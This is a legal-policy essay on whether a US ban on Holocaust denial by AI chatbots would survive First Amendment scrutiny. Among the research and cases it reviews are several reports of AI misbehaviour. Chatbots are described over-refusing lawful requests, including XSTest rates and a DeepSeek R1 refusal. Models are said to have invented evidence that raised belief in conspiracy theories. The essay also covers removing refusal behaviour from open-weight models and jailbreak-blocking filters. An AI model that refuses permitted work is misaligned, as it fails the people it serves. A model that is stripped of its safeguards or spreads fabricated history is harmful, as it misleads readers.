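The early evidence comes from *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a paper that UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress commissioned. It warned of invented facts, fake recordings, manipulation by extremists, biased data and oversimplified history, and gave examples of each. Google's Bard made up eyewitness testimony about lesser-known events. IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory* adds that ChatGPT invented campaigns of "Holocaust by drowning". The companies have long since replaced these models. The examples also fit the model statute badly, because they are inventions rather than denials, although deniers could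 use them to discredit genuine evidence.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has run much larger tests. In March 2025 it published results from asking four models, 8,600 times each, how far they agreed with various statements, including Holocaust conspiracy theories. Meta's Llama did worst overall. Meta objected that people normally ask chatbots open questions rather than making them choose from a list.

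The ADL's next large test used more realistic requests. Its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, according to the ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). They used survey questions, open requests, longer conversations, documents and images, and both people and software graded the answers. JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* reports that Claude scored 80 out of 100, followed by ChatGPT (57), DeepSeek (50), Gemini (49), Llama (31) and Grok (21).

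These scores measure how well a model recognises and rebuts hostile material, not how often it denies the Holocaust. The material includes anti-Zionist and extremist theories as well as classic antisemitism. The models generally did better on Holocaust denial than on extremist content, and worst when summarising documents. In one task, researchers gave them an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary with talking points supporting it. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why. That is a sensible way to test a product, but the novelist in (b) might make a similar request for a good reason.

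Researchers also define denial differently. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) counts an answer as denial if it fails to mention an atrocity or its severity. By that standard an answer could count as denial just for leaving something out, and the model statute probably does not cover omissions. Answers can also vary with the language of the prompt. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of answers about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, used 74 prompts in English, Ukrainian and Russian because earlier work had found large differences between languages. Grok's Auschwitz post was in French, so a test in English could have missed it.

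The clearest recent case of denial comes from a small chatbot called Uncensored AI, which advertises "unfiltered information". Thomas and Schumann (2026), reporting for Euronews in *Uncensored AI*, asked it whether the Holocaust was real. It replied that the Holocaust was a lie, that no gas chambers had been found at Auschwitz and that Hitler had wanted only to deport Jews to Madagascar. NewsGuard had tested the chatbot on other falsehoods, such as a claim that Israel killed the activist Charlie Kirk. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X had shared screenshots of the chatbot's answers on those topics. The chatbot sometimes gave more careful answers when the reporters repeated a question, and Euronews did not report how often it denied the Holocaust.

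Grok had failed in public twice before its Auschwitz posts. In May 2025 it questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, writing that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI had just announced that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff worked to remove the posts, and the company blamed a faulty update that had made Grok echo extremist posts for 16 hours. The ADL called Grok's behaviour "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*.

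A state could use the three episodes to show that the problem exists, at least at one large company. But Grok produces a huge number of answers, and a few notorious ones cannot show how often it gives such answers. The ADL's figures describe models from 2025, which the leading companies have since replaced.

The state would also have to explain why it singled out AI. In the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, researchers working with the United Nations and UNESCO collected almost 4,000 posts about the Holocaust from five social networks. Nearly half of the Telegram posts denied or distorted it. A court might ask why the state had left this older source of the same harm alone, as the Supreme Court did about Bugs Bunny cartoons in *Brown*. But the First Amendment would make a ban on denial by people even harder to defend.

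### Whether chatbots change what people believe

The evidence on persuasion is much better. In most of these experiments, people describe a conspiracy theory in their own words and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discuss it with a chatbot for a few minutes and rate it again. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, established the method. Its two experiments lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points. Later experiments, all with American adults, had similar results:

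| Experiment | Participants | Change in belief on the 100-point scale | Later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking antisemitic theories (Rabb and colleagues) | 1,224 | Down 13.1, compared with a control group | About half remained after five weeks |
| Debunking theories about two recent shootings (Costello and colleagues) | 472 and 1,042 | Down 7.0 and 7.5, compared with control groups | Mixed results for other theories after one to two months |
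| Debunking theories of all kinds (Costello and colleagues) | 1,290 and 903 | Down 10.9 and 14.6 | Measured only immediately |
| Arguing for or against theories (Costello and colleagues) | 3,996 in four experiments | Up 13.6 or down 12.1 in the first | Researchers corrected the falsehoods straight away |

The first experiment in the table is the closest to Holocaust denial. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a 2025 study by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues that the ADL published, tested people who believed at least one of six such theories. One was that the evidence for the Holocaust is "unreliable or exaggerated", which 267 people, about 11 per cent of those surveyed, rated as more likely true than false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk participants out of the theory they believed most strongly. The conversations reduced belief in each of the six theories,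 but less so among the most antisemitic participants. Merely telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory had much less effect than the conversations did.

These results show that a chatbot can correct Holocaust denial. The state needs evidence that a chatbot can also spread it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing that evidence. The researchers recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The ordinary version was nearly as persuasive, raising belief by 11.9 points.

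The team then tested four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. In a separate experiment, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points. The model could still mislead people by presenting true facts selectively, as Holocaust deniers have done for decades.

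*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why debunking conversations work by removing one feature at a time. Only removing the facts and reasoned arguments made a large difference, reducing the drop in belief to 3.8 points. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points without any conversation. If false evidence works the same way, one confident answer about typhus, ventilation and cyanide could influence an unsure reader.

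There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this to output (a). The models in the experiments tailored their arguments to persuade the participants, while the model in (a) only answers a question. The participants were already unsure about their theories, and most people who ask about Auschwitz have no such doubts. The increases were also easy to reverse. After the first experiment, a second conversation correcting the model's false claims left participants believing the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start.

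### From belief to harm

It is less certain whether false beliefs about the Holocaust lead people to treat Jews worse. Rabb and colleagues cite a British experiment in which 57 people read a conspiracy theory about Jews and the 11 September 2001 attacks, and became more prejudiced against Jews. Their own experiment, which tested whether debunking improves attitudes towards Jews, also gives some support. Debunking did not change attitudes on average, but it raised favourability by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale among the 266 participants who had started with an unfavourable view. By the researchers' preferred method, about half of that improvement remained after five weeks, but a simpler comparison of the groups at that point found no significant difference.

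There is even less evidence of a connection with violence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run shortly after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and shortly after the murder of Charlie Kirk. Debunking after Kirk's murder reduced belief in conspiracy theories but not support for political violence, which averaged about 12 out of 100 with or without the debunking. Support had little room to fall, so the result does not prove that the beliefs are harmless, but a state could not use the study to connect belief with violence.

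People who come to believe a theory may not spread it. In the experiment with the four newer models, debunking cut the share of participants who would post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points. The models that successfully argued for the theories raised that share by much less, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Participants wrote only mock posts, but a state would still need better evidence than this to show that denial spreads from chatbots to the wider public.

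Of the five interests, protecting the safety and equal standing of Jews is the best basis for the model statute. The Supreme Court accepted a similar interest in *R.A.V.*, antisemitic violence is real, and Waldron and Matsuda explain how denial could do harm even if it persuades no one. But the state would have no direct evidence that denial by AI models makes Jews less safe or drives them out of public life. The experiments mainly show that chatbots can change beliefs, which supports the interest courts are least likely to accept, the one in an accurate record.

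The missing evidence would be hard to collect. Researchers cannot ethically persuade people that the Holocaust was a hoax and let them believe it for a year, so they correct the falsehoods straight away and cannot observe any lasting harm. They could instead follow people who had seen denial from a chatbot by accident, but those people might differ from other users in ways that also affect their views. California's studies of video games had the same weakness. Under *Brown*, the state bears the risk of that uncertainty, even though a legislature might reasonably act on incomplete evidence when better evidence would be unethical to produce.

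## Whether a ban could be narrowly tailored

A court that accepted the safety and equal standing of Jews as a compelling interest would still have to decide whether the model statute was narrowly tailored to it. Judges look at how much harmless speech a law restricts, how much equally harmful speech it leaves alone, whether it would work, and whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. A serious enough failure on any one of these can make the law unconstitutional.

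### Lawful answers the statute would restrict

Read literally, the model statute covers the volunteered denial in (a), the novelist's speech in (b), the teacher's summary in (c) and the mistaken death toll in (d). A state court could narrow the statute by reading "denies" to mean that the system presents the denial as its own answer, which would exclude (b) and (c). Developers could not rely on that reading until a court adopted it, and federal courts are reluctant to rewrite a state's law.

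The words "grossly minimises" are harder to narrow. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* instructs its graders to fail any answer that uses "vague or softened language" to downplay harmful actions. That standard is reasonable for research, but a prosecutor who adopted it could pursue a developer over a bland paragraph. The phrase is also hard to apply to figures. In the audit *High-Risk Memories?*, ChatGPT estimated that 30,000 to 60,000 Jews were killed in September 1941 at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv. The established number is about 33,000. Nobody would call the low end of that range a gross minimisation, but a developer cannot know how much lower an estimate could go before a court would call it one.

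A ban would also give developers a reason to refuse lawful questions, because a missed denial could bring a penalty, while an unnecessary refusal usually does no more than annoy a customer. The Supreme Court had the same concern about booksellers in *Smith v. California*. Something similar happened in June 2019, when YouTube announced that it would remove videos denying the Holocaust. Within a day or so it had also deleted the channel of Scott Allsop, a history teacher whose archive clips included Nazi propaganda. YouTube later restored the channel. No law had required the removal, and a company facing fines would probably have taken even less care to avoid removing material like Allsop's.

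### How often models refuse lawful requests

Developers' own safety rules already lead models to refuse harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6 per cent. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but in the Oversight Board's tests some still refused to write flyers and poems criticising governments, even governments that tolerate criticism.

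*High-Risk Memories?* reports that safeguards stopped Google's Bard from answering some questions about the Second World War in English, but not in Ukrainian or Russian. The data are from September 2023, so the finding is mainly useful as a warning that the same rule can block different questions in different languages.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a safety test of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The user claimed to be a renowned historian working on a controversial book and asked for comments presenting alternative views, such as that the Holocaust is a myth. R1 mentioned a policy against denying well-documented events in its reasoning, then declined. Because this was a test, there was presumably no historian and the refusal did no harm. But a model usually cannot check who is asking, and the novelist in (b)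 might write nearly the same request.

When a company's own policy causes a refusal like this, the novelist can try another company, but the model statute would apply the same rule to every company.

### What a filter would block

The number of lawful answers a filter blocks for each denial it stops depends heavily on how rare denial is. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives 1,000,000 answers about the Holocaust and 1,000 of them are denial. Suppose also that a filter catches 95 per cent of the denials and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else. It stops 950 denials and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 lawful answers (1 per cent of 999,000), more than ten for every denial it stops.

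The result changes a great deal with the error rate:

| Lawful answers wrongly blocked | Number blocked | Denials stopped | Share of blocked answers that are denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 950 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 950 | 90% |

If models deny the Holocaust in 1,000 answers per million, the filter stops more denials than lawful answers only if it wrongly blocks less than about 0.095 per cent of lawful answers. If they do so in only 10 answers per million, the filter would stop nine or ten denials, and wrongly blocking 0.1 per cent of lawful answers would mean losing about 1,000 of them. A state that doesn't know how often models deny the Holocaust therefore can't say whether a filter would do more good than harm.

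Filters can have very low error rates in some settings. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters that block requests for help with weapons. They stopped about 95 per cent of attempts to get around its model's safeguards and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. A version from January 2026 refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. But ordinary traffic is mostly about recipes, code and homework, which are easy to distinguish from requests about nerve gas. A filter for Holocaust denial has to sort answers that are all about the Holocaust, many of which repeat a denier's claim to refute it.

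The filter's mistakes would also fall mostly on lawful answers that discuss or quote denial. Suppose that 20,000 of the 999,000 lawful answers do so, and that all 9,990 mistakes are among them. The filter would then block about half of the answers that teachers, novelists and researchers of antisemitism need most, even though its overall error rate was 1 per cent.

This arithmetic overstates the loss of lawful answers, because a developer can also reduce denial by training the model to answer more accurately. If the model in (a) explains how the SS used the gas chambers instead of claiming that they were for disinfection, the reader gets a better answer and nobody loses a lawful one. Most leading developers probably rely on training far more than on filters for this subject. But training leaves some errors, and the model statute allows none, so a cautious company would add a filter anyway.

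### Denial the statute would leave alone

The statute would not cover denial in books, websites, podcasts or posts that people write themselves. It could punish a company whose chatbot produced the claim that the gas chambers were for disinfection, but the same claim would remain lawful in a bestselling book.

Courts treat gaps in a law's coverage as a reason to doubt its purpose. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed the name of a woman who had reported a rape. Florida made it unlawful to publish such a name in any "instrument of mass communication", but not to spread it by other means. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper, partly because a neighbour could have spread the name maliciously without breaking that law. California's law had a similar gap in *Brown*, the video game case.

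The state's best answer comes from *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for judge in Florida, had signed a letter asking voters for campaign donations, though the state barred judicial candidates from personally asking for them. She objected that the rules still let a candidate's committee ask for money and let the candidate write thank-you notes to donors. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that a state may deal with the most pressing part of a problem without dealing with all of it at once.

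A state could give sensible reasons for starting with AI. A chatbot answers each person separately, seems neutral, and can adapt its arguments to a reader's doubts, which the persuasion experiments suggest is effective. A denier's book does none of this, and most people who buy one know that it denies the Holocaust. These reasons are better than any Florida had for treating newspapers differently from neighbours.

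If the danger is a persuasive machine that people trust, it is hard to see why the state would ban Holocaust denial but ignore chatbots that deny other genocides or invent crimes by Jews. Lawmakers could widen the statute to cover those claims, but it would then restrict even more speech.

### Whether a ban would reduce denial

Anyone who wants Holocaust denial from an AI model could still get it under a ban. Many capable models have freely downloadable weights, and a person who runs one at home is not offering it to the public. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed how to make 13 such models stop refusing requests by removing a single pattern from their internal calculations. An altered model might still answer a question about Auschwitz correctly, but it would also write a denialist pamphlet on request. The state could prosecute companies that publish weights, but not very effectively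 if they are abroad.

A ban could work better for people who never asked for denial, such as the reader in (a). Most of them use a few popular chatbots whose developers have offices, customers and money in the United States and would respond to a fine. But most of these companies already try to prevent denial, so a ban would add the least for this group.

The effects of Holocaust denial bans in Europe are difficult to evaluate. A worldwide ADL survey in 2014 classed people as antisemitic if they agreed with at least six of 11 stereotypes about Jews. By that standard, 37 per cent of adults in France and 27 per cent in Germany, which both had bans, were antisemitic, compared with 8 per cent in Britain and 4 per cent in Sweden, neither of which then had a specific ban on Holocaust denial. These figures don't show that bans cause antisemitism, since countries often adopted them because of their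 Nazi or collaborationist past and differ in many other ways.

Bans do not always deter committed deniers. Ursula Haverbeck spent more than two years in a German prison for denial, and a Hamburg court convicted her again in 2024, when she was 95. The UN and UNESCO study of posts from 2021 found that more than 80 per cent of German-language Telegram messages about the Holocaust denied or distorted it, compared with about half in English and French. On Facebook, which had banned denial in 2020, the share was about 8 per cent across all languages. Telegram removed very little, so German deniers may have moved there from stricter platforms.

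The best evidence for the state comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to remove illegal posts, including Holocaust denial. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, found that posts became less hateful after the law. Crimes against refugees also fell more in places where more people used far-right social media, by about 1 per cent for each standard deviation of use. Attitudes towards refugees did not change, and the paper suggests that the law worked partly by making it harder for attackers to coordinate.

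This suggests that fines on companies can change what people see online and may prevent some violence. But the study did not measure Holocaust denial or attacks on Jews. If the law worked by disrupting coordination between attackers, a ban on a chatbot's false answers about history would not have the same effect.

Suppressing extreme opinions might also backfire. The political scientist Jacob Ravndal compared far-right violence in 18 western European countries between 1990 and 2015. In northern Europe, the countries with the most violence had high immigration, weak anti-immigration parties, and extensive repression of far-right groups and opinions. This is weak evidence against a ban, because Ravndal could not separate denial bans from other forms of repression, and the violence may have caused the repression. An American state would still have to respond to the finding. A rule that restricted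 only what a chatbot says would probably cause less resentment than prosecuting its users for what they say.

### *Playboy*, *Ashcroft* and less restrictive means

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered signal bleed, which occurred when pictures or sound from scrambled sexual channels reached non-subscribers' homes, where children might see or hear them. A 1996 law required cable companies to block the channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most chose to limit the hours, even though 30 to 50 per cent of adult programming was watched before 10 p.m.

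Another section of the same law let any household ask its cable company to block a channel free of charge. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of subscribers did so in more than a year, and the government argued that this proved the milder rule did not work. The justices rejected that argument by five votes to four. Blocking on request might have been ineffective, but it was also possible that few parents knew about it, or that signal bleed did not bother many people. The government had to prove the first explanation, and the evidence was at best evenly balanced, in which case, Justice Kennedy wrote, "the tie goes to free expression".

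The relevant case on online speech is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). The Child Online Protection Act made it a crime to post sexual material harmful to minors for commercial purposes, with penalties of up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. A website had a defence if it checked ages, for example by asking for a credit card. The challengers proposed that the government encourage parents to install filters instead.

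Five justices thought the challengers were likely to win. Filters restrict speech only in homes that choose them, and adults can switch them off. They might also work better than the Act, because they can block material from abroad, where American prosecutors could not easily reach it. One witness had estimated that 40 per cent of the harmful material was foreign. A commission that Congress had set up scored filters at 6.5 to 7.4 for effectiveness, compared with 5.5 to 5.9 for age checks. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to prove filters were less effective than the Act, and could not win merely by pointing out their flaws.

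Justice Breyer argued in dissent that filters already existed when Congress passed the Act, and the problem had persisted despite them. Relying on filters, he said, meant doing nothing new, which is always less restrictive but does not solve the problem. The majority answered that filters were a real alternative because the government could do more to promote them. After a trial, lower courts struck the Act down, and in 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear another appeal.

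*Ashcroft* is more favourable to a state than it may seem, because it concerned a preliminary order and a factual record that was five years old. In *Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court called *Ashcroft* a narrow decision and said that both it and *Playboy* involved outright bans. The model statute is also an outright ban, so that distinction would not help the state.

The state would have to compare its statute with at least six milder measures:

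- **Corrections.** Museums and officials can publicly rebut a false answer, and the developer can post a correction, as Grok did. In *Alvarez*, four justices suggested a public database of medal winners as a remedy for false claims. A state could similarly give developers verified archive material and test questions, or test popular chatbots itself and publish the results. Corrections do little for someone who saw the original answer in private and never sees the rebuttal.
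- **Education.** Schools can teach both the history and the usual tricks of denial. This helps against denial from every source, though it takes years and misses most adults.
- **Labels.** A notice that the system makes mistakes restricts nothing, but people soon learn to ignore such notices, and it would not tell them which answer was false.
- **User settings.** A developer could have the model avoid denialist material by default, but let adults request it for fiction or research. That would suit the novelist, and the reader in (a) would never see denial unless he asked for it. The state could encourage such a setting, as Congress encouraged libraries to use filters.
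- **Developers' own policies.** Companies can change their training within weeks when they find a problem, and can weigh context in a way that a statute cannot. This depends on their willingness to do it.
- **Enforcement of existing law.** As Lyons points out, a state can already punish a chatbot's unprotected speech, but that would not prevent (a).

User settings and developers' own policies are the strongest alternatives to a ban. On a mainstream chatbot, they would probably prevent nearly as much Holocaust denial as a ban would, with fewer refusals of lawful requests. As the state could point out, they would not work against a company like Gab, which instructed its chatbots to deny the Holocaust. But most of Gab's users know what kind of platform they are using, and under *Playboy* the state would need evidence that a ban would work better. It might not work much better if such a company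 could move abroad or publish its model's weights.

A survivor's distress would be an especially weak basis for the ban at this stage. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Playboy* that when a content-based rule aims to protect listeners' sensibilities, free expression generally prevails even if no milder rule would work, because people can look away. A survivor who has asked a question and read the answer can't easily look away, but the Court made no exception for such cases.

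### How often speech laws survive strict scrutiny

Lower courts have upheld laws under strict scrutiny much more often than the Supreme Court, whose record makes the test look almost impossible to pass. Winkler (2006), in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, collected every published federal ruling from 1990 to 2003 that applied strict scrutiny and finally decided the case. Laws survived in 30 per cent of the 459 applications. Governments did worst in free speech cases, where 22 per cent of 222 laws survived. That figure drops to 18 per cent without cases about access to courts, which do not really involve restrictions on speech.

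The averages conceal large differences:

| Type of speech rule | Survived | Number of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | 59% | 37 |
| State | 21% | 114 |
| Local | 4% | 70 |
| Viewpoint discrimination in public forums | 4% | 28 |
| Miscellaneous speech restrictions | 10% | 41 |
| Indecency on the internet | 0% | 5 |

The only viewpoint-based rule to survive the compelling-interest test let a county keep a pro-marijuana group from running a booth at a family fair. Courts also struck down all four bans on false accusations against public officials, which resemble the model statute in punishing falsehood. Of the 57 campaign speech laws that failed for a clear reason, 47 had a compelling aim but were not narrowly tailored to it.

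Winkler warns that unpublished rulings might include more laws that survived. He also left out preliminary orders, where courts first decide many modern challenges to internet laws. The figures also predate *Reed* (2015), which required courts to treat more laws as content-based, so the mix of cases is probably different now. The figures are a rough guide to a law's chances, and a state law that discriminates by viewpoint has a poor chance of surviving.

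A state that somehow obtained intermediate scrutiny would have a better chance, though a smaller one than it once had. Valeska (2026), in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*, examined 434 federal appeals decided under versions of that test between 2006 and 2025. Challengers won about 40 per cent of them, up from roughly 27 per cent in an earlier study of 1983 to 2005. Valeska thinks *TikTok* and *Paxton* may signal a return to a more lenient approach.

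Three Supreme Court decisions are the usual examples of speech laws that passed strict scrutiny:

*Burson v. Freeman* (1992) upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, which left people free to campaign everywhere else. Four justices applied strict scrutiny, and a fifth voted to uphold the ban on other grounds. The four relied on the long history of voter intimidation, the existence of similar zones in every state, and common sense. They did not require proof that 100 feet was the right distance.

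In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups, even when the support was training in peaceful methods, because Congress had found that any help could free up a group's resources for violence.

*Williams-Yulee* upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for money because the ban covered only that act and left candidates free to discuss any issue. Roberts wrote that such a law must be "narrowly tailored, not 'perfectly tailored'".

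Each of these laws restricted a particular place, relationship or request without choosing a side in a public debate, and left people free to express the same opinion elsewhere. State courts have also upheld a few speech laws under strict scrutiny, including Minnesota's law on private sexual images in *State v. Casillas*. An American state defending a denial ban could not rely on tradition, as Tennessee did, or on deference about foreign affairs, as the federal government did in *Holder*.

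### The best case for a ban, and a redrafted statute

A supporter of a ban could still argue that AI is a new case. The statute would not silence anyone, since deniers could still publish books, make speeches and post whatever they liked. The model would lose nothing, since it has no conscience to violate or career to ruin. The reader in (a) asked what happened at Auschwitz, so a false answer gives him nothing he wanted. If the law required intent and exempted fiction and teaching, it would hardly affect novelists, teachers or honest developers.

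This argument is stronger than critics of speech regulation usually admit. The worst features of European denial bans are the prosecution of individuals for their opinions and the fear it can cause among others. A modest fine on a company that deliberately builds a lying history tutor would have neither effect on the same scale. A legislature might write it like this:

> "No company may knowingly offer the public an AI system that it has designed to assert, as its own answer to a factual question, that the Nazis did not murder the Jews or did not use gas chambers to do so. The state must prove that the answer was not fiction, teaching, research, reporting or an account of someone else's views. The penalty is a civil fine."

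The second sentence requires the state to prove that no exemption applies. In *Ashcroft*, a website that had checked ages could still face prosecution and have to prove its defence at trial, and the justices thought this risk would frighten people into silence. In *Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court drew the same distinction and noted that Texas itself had to prove that a website had not checked ages.

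The redraft changes the result for most of the five outputs:

| Output | Model statute | Redrafted statute |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Denial the developer did not intend | Forbidden | Allowed |
| (a) Denial the developer designed the system to give | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| (b) Speech for the novelist | Forbidden on a literal reading | Allowed |
| (c) Summary for the teacher | Forbidden on a literal reading | Allowed |
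| (d) Mistaken death toll | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| (e) Historians' dispute | At risk from a careless prosecutor | Allowed |

The redraft mostly solves the problem of overreach. A developer that tries to prevent denial is not punished for an occasional failure, so it has no reason to install a crude filter.

But the redraft would no longer cover the kind of episode that prompted the debate. Grok's Auschwitz post would be lawful unless the state could prove that xAI had designed Grok to deny the gas chambers. The redraft would mainly apply to Gab and a few imitators, which have small audiences. The First Amendment also protects these developers most strongly, because they have the best claim that the output is their own editorial choice.

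Lawmakers could try to bring accidental denials back under the ban by fining companies that ignore complaints. A developer would have to take reasonable steps within, say, seven days of learning that its system had denied the Holocaust. This would apply to a company that left a post like Grok's online for weeks, and notice plays a similar role in Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. But deniers, activists and rivals could all send complaints, and a company that received thousands might find it cheaper to block the subject. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern about a notice rule in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), warning that opponents of a message could use complaints to suppress it.

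Requiring the company to know that denial is false would bring the ban closer to fraud and defamation laws, which courts accept. But a committed denier running the company would testify that he believed the denial, and the state would have to prove otherwise. Without the knowledge requirement, the law would let the state punish a company for a sincere opinion.

The other weaknesses remain. The redraft still forbids only one side of a question, and the freedom to speak elsewhere did not save Colorado's law in *Chiles*. The redraft would not reach foreign operators or people who download a model. The state would also have to explain why it could not instead make Gab show users the instructions it gives its chatbot. Disclosure would not persuade deniers to leave, but it would protect people who had mistaken the chatbot for a neutral source, who have the strongest claim to protection.

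Whether a redrafted ban would survive depends partly on what judges think strict scrutiny is for. In *Strict Judicial Scrutiny*, Fallon (2007) identifies at least three versions of the test that courts apply. One forbids almost all restrictions on speech, with exceptions only for emergencies. Another weighs the harm a law prevents against the speech it restricts. The third is meant to expose improper motives, such as a wish to suppress an unpopular idea.

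A judge who weighed harms might uphold the redraft because it restricts very little valuable speech, but would also notice that it could prevent little harm. A judge looking for improper motives would ask why a state so concerned about false history had outlawed only one falsehood. The redraft would fail under the first version of the test, however carefully lawmakers had worded it, and the justices' treatment of viewpoint discrimination in *Chiles* suggests that they are closest to that version.

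## How courts have ruled on laws against AI-made content

The forecast that an American court would strike down the model statute rests mostly on cases about human speakers. Since 2024, judges have also ruled on laws written for AI-made content. These laws covered fake videos of politicians and fake nude images of real people, not claims about history. Judges decided several of the cases on procedural grounds, without resolving the free speech question.

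### California's two election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws against deceptive election content. Kohls challenged the laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee brought related challenges.

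One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed faked content about candidates, election officials or voting machines in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. It covered them only if they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Anyone who received the content could sue. Parody was lawful only with a label in letters as large as the largest other text on the screen. On Kohls's video, that label would have filled the screen.

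John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024. He applied strict scrutiny because he found the law content-based. He accepted that California has an interest in fair elections, but thought it had used "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law punished content that was likely to harm a candidate's prospects even if it never did, so it went well beyond defamation. Candidates could also answer a fake publicly or sue under existing law. He left in place only a rule requiring a spoken notice on audio recordings. In August 2025 he gave final judgment against AB 2839.

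The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label certain election fakes after users reported them. Mendez struck it down the same month without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. He relied on Section 230, which protects websites from liability for other people's posts. That protection probably does not extend to what an AI model writes, so the ruling is a poor guide to how courts would treat a ban on Holocaust denial by AI models, although people often count it as another free speech victory.

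### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted. The ban applied from February of each election year until the general election. It did not cover media that carried a disclaimer, and it mostly exempted broadcasters. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who shares political satire, challenged the law.

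In January 2026, federal judge Shanlyn Park ruled that Hawaii's Act 191 violated the First Amendment and barred the state from enforcing it. She applied strict scrutiny and found that the law was not narrowly tailored. California's AB 2839 had failed on the same ground.

Both states' laws punished only people who knew their content was deceptive or were reckless about it. The model statute has no such requirement, so a developer could make the same objections with more force. But these rulings do not help settle whether the First Amendment covers what an AI model writes, because Kohls wrote his own script and used AI to imitate a voice, so the speaker was clearly human.

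### Minnesota's election law and the cost of waiting

Minnesota has a similar law still in force. Since 2023 it has been a crime there to share a "deep fake" without the depicted person's consent in the run-up to an election, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Colloton (2026), chief judge of the region's federal appeals court, quotes the law's definition, which covers material so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows something the person depicted really said or did.

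Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reposted his Harris video. Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it on 10 January 2025. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the judge found that the law did not cover Kohls's own posts because he had labelled them parody. Franson could sue because she had shared Musk's unlabelled version. But she had voted for the law in 2023 and waited 16 months to challenge it, which the judge took as a sign that she faced no urgent harm.

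The state's expert on misinformation in this case, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, had used AI to help draft his declaration and had not noticed that it cited studies that did not exist. Provinzino excluded the declaration. The mistake did not affect the result, because she never had to decide whether deepfakes harm elections, but a state defending a speech law under strict scrutiny would need sound evidence of harm.

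The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld her decision on 9 February 2026. Kohls had argued that he would lose income if people became afraid to share his videos. The court replied that he could not rely on an "unsupported assumption" about what YouTube or X users might do, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy. It agreed that Franson's delay justified refusing an injunction.

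In March the plaintiffs asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. In the petition, HLLI (2026) objected that the word "parody" appears in the title of Kohls's post but not in the video. The objection is reasonable, since a video easily loses its title when others repost it. But the state was still citing the February decision as good law in August, so the petition had evidently not overturned it by then.

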